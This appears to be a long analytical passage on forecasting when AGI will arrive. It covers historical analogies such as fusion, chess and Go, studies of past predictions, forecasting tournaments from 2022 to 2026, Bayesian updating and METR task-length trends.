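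Dreyfus was right that the methods of his time would stall. The rule-based programs of the 1960s did not lead to fluent translation or common sense, and researchers made most of the later progress by training neural networks on examples. He was wrong if he meant that digital computers could never do these things, since neural networks run on digital computers. His comparison of AI to alchemy can mean that the goal is impossible or that the method is wrong, and only the second reading has held up. The second reading also fits alchemy itself, because chemistry cannot turn lead into gold but nuclear physicists can, at great expense.

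He also compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the Moon. He was replying, in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, to researchers who counted every better program as a step toward the final goal. The comparison fits computer chess well, since forty years of improvement produced very little that was useful elsewhere. But developers of language models kept enlarging and retraining the same kind of system, and it became better at many unrelated tasks, so the comparison fits poorly there. We don't know whether this approach will lead to AGI, so the general claim cannot be tested yet.

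McCarthy's own comparison was a joke. In the 1970s he said that human-level AI would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, and that the Einsteins had to come first. Another version adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, and an obituary in the New York Times has 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of a Manhattan Project. Most of this can't be tested because there is no way to measure scientific talent in Einsteins, but the money is easier to check. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, which is more than $30 billion today, so 0.3 of it would be about $10 billion. Large technology companies have been spending more than that on AI data centres every month since 2025. If AGI has not arrived, McCarthy's budget was much too small. He was more serious about the order, meaning that no amount of money would replace missing ideas. That is harder to judge because today's researchers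 had both money and new ideas.

The comparison behind Japan's Fifth Generation project came from the history of hardware. Engineers counted vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips as four generations of computer. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build a fifth, which would reason from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. The project built working parallel computers and spent about $400 million, but by its end in 1992 it had not come close to those larger aims. AI systems now do most of what the planners wanted, some thirty years late and by different methods. Each earlier generation had put better components into machines that people already understood, but better components weren't enough to produce a machine that could hold a conversation, because nobody knew how to build one.

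In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, suggested it was too soon to worry about evil AI by comparing that fear to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed on Mars yet, but within ten years AI developers were routinely testing their models for deception. The comparison gave no date for AGI, so it can't be wrong about that, but it was poor advice about when safety work would become relevant.

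### Chess and Go

Games gave researchers a target with fixed rules and a clear winner. People confused forecasts of when a machine would win with forecasts of what its victory would imply about intelligence in general.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997. He also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem within ten years. How late that prediction was depends on how important the theorem has to be. It was 59 years late if the standard is the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November 2026.

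In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He was wrong, since Deep Blue beat the world champion without general intelligence. It searched about 200 million positions a second, which no person can do, so its success was little help in understanding the abilities that a human champion uses.

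Go replaced chess in this role after 1997. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had written that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles are more a matter of judgment, and that programmers would have to either formalise those principles or write a program that learned. He was right on both counts. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten more years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, nineteen years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's.

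Hut's comparison with chess was correct for programs that searched as Deep Blue did. Go has far more possible moves, so such a program would have needed vastly more computation. But AlphaGo's designers trained neural networks to evaluate positions, which greatly reduced the amount of searching. As with Rutherford and the proton accelerator, a reasonable estimate stopped being useful once someone found a new method.

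### Ninety-five predictions

To judge how well AI forecasters do in general, we need a collection of predictions that, unlike the famous mistakes, weren't chosen for being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the best-known one in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit group concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human cognitive abilities, which is close to AGI as defined here but sets no condition on cost.

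Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if the author gave a range, and the stated year if the author gave one with a 50 percent chance. He used the date unchanged when someone predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI. He classed 62 predictions as expert because their authors worked in AI, software or a related field, and 33 as non-expert, most of which came from writers and amateurs.

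The experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were later than 2100. If two predictions are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so we can tell that many of these forecasts were bad before knowing which.

However, the predictions did cluster, with 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts expecting AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of their prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped and suspected that both groups were guessing in the same way.

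They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the idea has little support.

Armstrong and Sotala blame the poor results mainly on the lack of feedback about AGI forecasts. They also distinguish work that needs mainly labour and money, which people can predict fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind and took its age as a hint that a proof was not close, but a proof came fourteen years later.

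The finding about experts is less secure than its fame suggests. In the sample, 34 percent of the experts' predictions and 39 percent of the others' fell in the cluster, but with so few predictions, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. The resemblance to failed predictions arises partly because a forecast could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so a prediction of AI in 2050 could not be among the failures. The paper also acknowledges that two groups can have similar spreads of dates even if one is more accurate.

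AI Impacts cleaned and reanalysed the data in 2015. It recorded two years for each prediction instead of one: the last year in which the author thought AI probably wouldn't exist and the first in which the author thought it probably would. The medians were 2033 and 2037. Like Armstrong and Sotala, the group found almost no relation between people's ages and their forecasts. It also found that people predicted similar waits for AI before and after 2000, although the few predictions from the earliest decades were probably more optimistic.

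But AI Impacts did find differences between kinds of expert, which are lost when all experts are grouped together. People working specifically on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, and futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. Selection probably explains this, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. Public predictions also gave earlier dates than similar people gave in surveys, perhaps because someone who expects AI in two hundred years has little reason to publish that prediction.

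Some of the AI forecasts that cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead may turn out to be correct. Someone who gave that answer in 1970 was wrong, but someone who gave it in 2010 was predicting AGI between 2026 and 2035, which many forecasters now think likely. If they are right, the 2010 forecast will have been accurate, but the forecaster will deserve little credit for repeating a customary answer.

### Which way the errors ran

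The table gives the claims that depended on a comparison, including fusion, where the comparison was implicit.

| Claim | Year | Comparison | What it implied | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times on flight | 1903 | Evolution of wings | 1 to 10 million years | Wrong: ten weeks |
| Newcomb on flight | 1903 | Squaring the circle | Perhaps never | Wrong: eight weeks |
| Frisch on chain reactions | 1939 | Surviving uranium deposits | Impossible | Wrong: under four years |
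| Dartmouth proposal | 1955 | A summer research project | A significant advance in two months | Wrong: much slower |
| Simon on chess | 1957 | Chess as a milestone for AI | Champion by 1967 | Wrong: 1997 |
| Cockcroft on fusion power | 1958 | Fission power | Commercial power by about 1978 | Wrong: no plant yet |
| Dreyfus on AI | 1965 | Alchemy | Current methods would stall | Right about the methods, wrong about digital computers |
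| Dreyfus on progress | 1972 | Climbing a tree to reach the Moon | Better programs bring AGI no closer | Right about chess, otherwise untestable so far |
| McCarthy on AGI | 1970s | Einsteins and the Manhattan Project | New ideas, then about $10 billion in today's money | Money far too low, the rest untestable |
| Hofstadter on chess | 1979 | Chess as a test of general intelligence | A champion program could also discuss poetry | Wrong: 1997 |
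| Fifth Generation project | 1982 | Four generations of hardware | Conversing, reasoning computers by about 1992 | Wrong: about thirty years late |
| Hut on Go | 1997 | Chess | A century or more | Wrong: 19 years |
| Ng on dangerous AI | 2015 | Overpopulation on Mars | No need to worry for a very long time | Wrong: practical work within ten years |

The errors ran in both directions, so no single correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have helped. They followed a rough pattern. Cockcroft, the Dartmouth organisers, Simon and the Japanese planners were describing their own programmes, and their forecasts were too early. Newcomb, Frisch, Hut and Ng were explaining why something was hard or remote, and theirs were too late. The forecast date should probably be moved later when the forecaster is asking for money, and earlier when the forecast only lists the faults of current methods.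 Wilbur Wright, who was pessimistic about his own project, and Szilard in December 1938 are exceptions. The number of wrong answers in the table doesn't show how often such forecasts fail, because people remember these claims largely for being wrong.

Some of these anecdotes are better documented than others. Newcomb, Dreyfus and the Dartmouth organisers put their claims in print, so anyone can check the wording. Fermi's ten percent and Wright's fifty years each depend on one man's memory, while McCarthy's joke and Rutherford's speech survive in versions that differ on the words that matter. Such stories show that a well-informed person can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but they can't support a figure for how often that happens. A forecaster who quotes one should give the original wording and say who reported it.

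## How base-rate forecasters did on AI from 2022 to 2026

Few of those historical forecasters gave probabilities for questions with deadlines. Since 2022 hundreds of people have done so for AI, and many of the deadlines have passed. Some were superforecasters, who have a reputation for starting from base rates, so their results are the closest thing we have to a test of the outside view on AI.

### The 2022 tournament

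From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields. They forecast individually, discussed their forecasts in teams, and could win prizes for good written explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

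Four of those questions were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
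| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3 percent happen about once in 43 times, so a single miss like this could be bad luck. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck, but they aren't four separate pieces of evidence, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them.

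On climate technology, the participants made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000 tonnes. The machines removed about 10,000 tonnes.

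Applying one general discount to hard technology would therefore have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The superforecasters allow a better comparison between the two fields because the same group answered both sets of questions, while the AI and climate experts were presumably different people.

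Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters did worse on the AI questions but made up the difference on other subjects, so the AI results alone don't show that they are bad at forecasting in general.

### Forecasters against simple rules

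The institute also compared the participants with two rules that need no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule, although they did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

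Simple formulas had also beaten the experts in Tetlock's tournament of 1987 to 2003. Both rules did well in the newer tournament partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But someone who assumed no change would have missed every AI benchmark result in the table. The comparison also covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that a trend line drawn in 2022 would have predicted the AI scores.

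Forecasters do beat the crudest kind of base rate, Laplace's rule of succession. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on surveys of AI experts, cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and gives more weight to forecasters with a good record. Metaculus's forecasts scored much better than Laplace's rule, by 1.25 points over all the questions but only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

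### The reasons they gave

The best evidence on how the superforecasters reasoned doesn't show whether base rates led to their low numbers. It comes from the summaries that each team wrote, which Hadshar quotes at length in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The quoted passages concern long-range questions, such as when advanced AI will exist and whether it will cause a catastrophe, and don't explain how anybody arrived at 2.3 percent for the olympiad.

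The teams did discuss history. One said its members disagreed mainly because some projected from the latest models while others took "the long view", noting that people have talked about AI for some 75 years and made many forecasts that proved too optimistic. Several teams mentioned Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions. Another compared AI with driverless cars, where about 90 percent of the problem had taken 10 percent of the work and progress on the rest was very slow. It added that earlier machine learning methods had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits, and that nobody can tell where a curve will flatten while it is still rising steeply.

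Most of these comparisons are analogies. A forecaster can't calculate a rate from the driverless car alone, and the teams recalled failed AI predictions without counting the successful ones. The closest to a calculated base rate in the quoted passages is Davidson's estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which one team listed alongside expert opinion and the biological anchors. Hadshar treats that list as a reason to expect AI sooner.

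That is less odd than it sounds, because the superforecasters were more sceptical than Davidson's method. With his best guess of 1 in 300, the calendar rule gives a chance of AGI between the end of 2022 and the end of 2030 of

8 / (300 + 66 + 8 − 1) = 8/373, or 2.1 percent

The superforecasters gave a median probability of 1 percent to a related event, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A superforecaster who had copied Davidson's rule would have given a higher number, though some of the difference may reflect doubts about whether Bostrom would say so.

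History also gave forecasters reasons to expect faster progress. The team that mentioned driverless cars noted that AI researchers had often reached supposedly impossible goals within a decade or two, and sooner than people expected. Using a base rate drawn from AI's own milestones could have raised the forecasts.

Forecasters who relied on other methods also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, in which professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters were too cautious again in a follow-up contest for 2023, it adds, and AI experts were even more cautious. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group has a consistent advantage.

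The surveys that Alexander reviews suggest another cause. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. By his count, six came earlier than their median dates and six came later. Researchers answered the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. The 2022 group expected a computer to win at top-level poker in 2027, though one had done it in 2019. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. Alexander suspects that people partly choose a number of years that sounds about right for a hard problem, and give much the same number whenever someone asks.

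The superforecasters may also have talked one another into forecasts that were too low. During the tournament, the spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35 percent. But only nine AI experts answered that question, and nobody has yet compared superforecasters told to use base rates for AI with others told not to, so we can still only guess what caused the low forecasts.

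### The AI Digest survey

A group with very different expectations did better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Ajeya Cotra, who devised the biological anchors forecast, came third.

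| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

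Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for software repairs was too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded score was 66.3 percent, but that score was later corrected to 72.6 percent, which makes the error nearly 13 points. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave participants who answered afterward an advantage. The model scored 24 percent on FrontierMath, so forecasting 40 percent was much less daring after that.

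Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Epoch AI infers from the reasons they gave that some did not extend the existing trend and only said that the tasks looked hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of seeming to have built a hacking tool.

Revenue was a more serious miss. The survey's starting value for annualised revenue, which is the current rate of income scaled to a full year, was already out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The participants were among the people most bullish about AI, and many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Starting from the right number, the more optimistic of them would have forecast $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Extrapolating a trend helps little in a year when growth speeds up that much.

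They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

This doesn't show that extending trends beats using base rates, because the AI Digest forecasts were for one year ahead, while the tournament's were for up to three, and the people who answered had chosen to follow AI closely.

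### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, and regularly publishes their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. AI did so in November 2026, when it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the panel expected this to happen later, but a forecaster who gave 60 percent had correctly rated it more likely than not by 2040.

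The coding forecasts were worse. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. The jump in ability was smaller than the percentages make it look, but the forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

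In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system could complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but their median date for eight-hour tasks was now 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

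In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares forecasts from several groups with the outcomes. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months typically took six to 18. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

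AI researchers had been especially wrong about mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, which was about 28 years too late. Todd did no better, giving it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He thinks AI probably solved such a problem in September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, when OpenAI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Nobody had formally validated that solution when he wrote in October.

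Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to stress that progress was fast. But he also reports his own errors. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did, and the score had reached 94 percent by September. His revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

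Extrapolating a trend does not avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. The forecaster still has to choose the starting year and the shape of the curve, and those choices can matter as much as choosing between fusion and flight as a comparison. In early 2025, a forecaster could extend the average pace of several years or the faster pace that had begun in 2024. By his own account, Todd often picked a point halfway between them, and the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged what steady progress looks like when a score grows by multiplication. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period, the same pace takes it from 10 to 20 percent in a period of the same length, but he had expected 10 to 12.

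### Whether these results bear on AGI

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and reply that nobody was forecasting AGI. AI can have high scores and high revenue without being able to do most people's jobs. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on a program with millions of lines of code. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

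This reply is right that Davidson's model made no prediction about benchmarks, so a surprising benchmark score can't refute it. Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range view to believe. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The scores therefore fit both views about equally well, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest human-level AI around 2030, the participants' median date.

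The reply doesn't work for every long-range forecast, though. Some people put AGI far away because they expected language models to stall on mathematics or programming, and they now need a different reason. Someone who doubted that AI would ever be reliable enough to run a company without supervision has much less reason to revise their forecast.

There is also reason to doubt the long-range forecasts before they come due, because some are inconsistent. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The experts were even more inconsistent, giving 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. These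 answers suggest that neither group had thought the question through.

The wording of the newer panel's questions causes a different problem. Its median date of 2050 for AGI is the year in which experts expect more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists, if that ever happens. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the panel for a related question, which asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The panel's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 30 percent likely, and expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 5 percent to claim it if it doesn't. The forecaster's best single guess at the share is then 5 percent.

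The next real test comes in 2030, when the tournament's question about Bostrom closes. The superforecasters gave him a 1 percent chance of affirming by then that AGI exists, and the only five AI experts who answered gave 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Otherwise it will barely separate the two groups, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99 percent and the experts gave it 91 percent.

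## Judging a new comparison step by step

The claim that AGI is as hard as fusion power has implications for dates, causes and rates of progress. A forecaster can check some of them now and judge the claim without waiting for the 2030 deadline.

### What the fusion comparison predicts

Fusion research is unfinished, so it gives only a minimum duration. Princeton's fusion programme began in 1951, which makes the minimum 75 years. AI research began in 1956, so the claim that AGI will take at least as long as fusion, taken literally, rules out only an arrival before 2031. Most people who make the claim probably mean something stronger.

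Getting a later date from the comparison with fusion requires a forecast of when fusion will succeed. If the first power plant opens in 2050, fusion will have taken 99 years, and the same wait would put AGI in 2055. But the 2050 date needs its own evidence, and fusion forecasts have a poor record.

A forecaster can also turn the comparison into a probability. Under Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, a goal that has stayed open for 75 years, as fusion has, has a 10/85 chance, or about 12 percent, of success in the next ten. That is higher than the 8 percent Davidson gave AGI by 2036, so on this reading the comparison is mildly optimistic. Applying the rule directly to AGI, without the fusion comparison, gives 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The two figures nearly match because the rule depends only on how long people have been trying, which is about the same for both goals.

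### Which features should affect the wait

People usually compare AGI with fusion because experts have promised both for decades. That is a fact about forecasters, and it doesn't make either goal harder. Stars and brains are reasons to think fusion and AGI are possible, but they don't indicate when either will be achieved. The need for very large machines is a better reason to expect a long wait, because they take years to build and need funding.

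But AI researchers get results much faster than fusion researchers do. The partners in ITER signed their agreement in 2006, 33 years before the reactor's first planned experiments with the fuel a power plant would use. In AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Thirteen models in turn set a record on it between September 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about one every eight weeks. Researchers run many smaller experiments in between.

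AI also earns money before it reaches the goal. Fusion has never sold any electricity, so its budgets have depended on how worried governments were about energy. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Income like this makes a twenty-year funding shortage less likely, but it could also pull researchers toward products and away from AGI. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, a group of professional forecasters cites commercial incentives as one reason it expected slower progress than some of its colleagues did.

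Progress can be measured in both fusion and AI, but fusion's measure is better in one respect. Physicists multiply a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat, and they can calculate the value at which the plasma keeps itself hot. AI has several rising scores, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

On fusion's own curve, the best value for tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that include ITER, rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. It then hardly moved for two decades because nobody had finished a bigger machine. AI's curves could flatten in the same way if the next training run cost more than any company would pay. This is probably the most valuable part of the comparison, and people can investigate it because it is a claim about a cause, unlike the general judgment "as hard as fusion".

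### What other cases suggest

The electronics study supported using several comparison cases rather than the single closest one, so a forecaster should consider other goals besides fusion. If fast, cheap experiments matter, goals that had them should have taken less time. Nuclear fission fits, since Szilard and Zinn needed only a small laboratory experiment to find the neutrons, and a reactor followed within four years. The Wright brothers could test a wing shape in a wind tunnel in minutes, and they flew four years after they started on the problem.

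A sceptic about AGI would choose driverless cars as the comparison. Engineers could change the software and test it on the road the same day, yet the cars arrived years later than their makers had promised because rare situations kept causing trouble. Fast experiments seem to help most when a few successes are enough, and less when a system has to be reliable almost all the time. AGI needs both new abilities and reliability, so these cases weaken the comparison with fusion but don't show that AGI will arrive soon.

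### What would count against it

Anyone who still believes the comparison should write down what would change their mind. If AI is following fusion's path, progress should slow sharply as the machines become too expensive. They could therefore promise to drop the comparison if Epoch AI's index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, is still rising that fast at the end of 2028.

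A believer who thinks such scores are irrelevant could choose a more practical test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The believer could agree that the comparison has failed if a model meets that standard by a stated date. Either promise is reasonable, as long as the believer doesn't switch tests after the chosen one goes against them.

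### Combining a comparison with direct evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far direct evidence should move a base rate such as Davidson's. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that 50 percent of worlds in which AGI arrives by 2036 would show as much progress by now as ours has, but only 5 percent of worlds in which it arrives later or never would. The ratio is then 50/5, or 10. A forecaster who starts with a probability of 8 percent has odds of 8 to 92. Multiplying these by 10 gives odds of 80 to 92, which is a probability of 80/172, or 47 percent.

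The table does the same for Davidson's low, central and high estimates. The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Starting chance of AGI by 2036 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% | 99.5% |

Direct evidence makes the choice of reference class matter less only when that evidence is very strong. Before any evidence, the highest and lowest estimates are 17 percentage points apart. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 widens the gap to 60 points, a ratio of 100 leaves it at 46, and a ratio of 1,000 reduces it to about 9. So two people who chose different classes can disagree more after seeing moderate evidence than before, even if they agree on how strong it is.

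A ratio of 100 is hard to defend because it means that progress like today's would appear in at most one in a hundred of the worlds without AGI by 2036. It is easy to imagine a world where AI proves theorems and writes software but is still too unreliable in 2036 to run a business. A ratio of 10 or less seems easier to justify, though that is also a judgment.

Counting the same evidence twice can make the ratio too high. A forecaster might assign a ratio of 10 to progress on long software tasks and another 10 to Epoch AI's index, then multiply them to get 100. That would be correct only if the two measures were unrelated, both in worlds with AGI by 2036 and in worlds without it, but the same better models raise both. Starting from 8 percent, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of 47 percent, while a ratio of 100 gives 90 percent.

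The starting figures also date from 2020. With fewer years left until 2036, Davidson's method would now give somewhat lower ones.

### Task length and the capabilities index

METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. Its researchers fit a curve that predicts the system's success rate from how long the tasks took people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task is for a person, and the AI system usually works several times faster.

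When a system has a two-hour horizon, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

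Horizons have grown faster than even close observers expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January, when the longest 50 percent horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

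METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, after a period in which the time horizon doubled about every four months. Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

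Scores on the capabilities index have also been rising faster. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since reasoning models appeared. The record was 162.5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That rise of 11.5 points in five months is about twice the rate of 14 points a year. The measurement errors are a few points either way, but so far the index shows no sign of the slowdown that the fusion comparison predicts.

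### Why a trend is not yet a date

To predict a date from a rising trend, a forecaster has to decide what level counts as AGI. The index doesn't define that level. Epoch AI set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Time horizons have units people understand, but they have the same problem. The table starts from METR's 80 percent result of about 3.1 hours in May 2026 and extends it using two constant doubling times, which are the AI Futures Project's typical estimates before and after its forecasters revised them in April.

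| Task length needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2029 | 2030 |
| Three working years | 2029 | 2031 |
| Ten working years | 2030 | 2032 |

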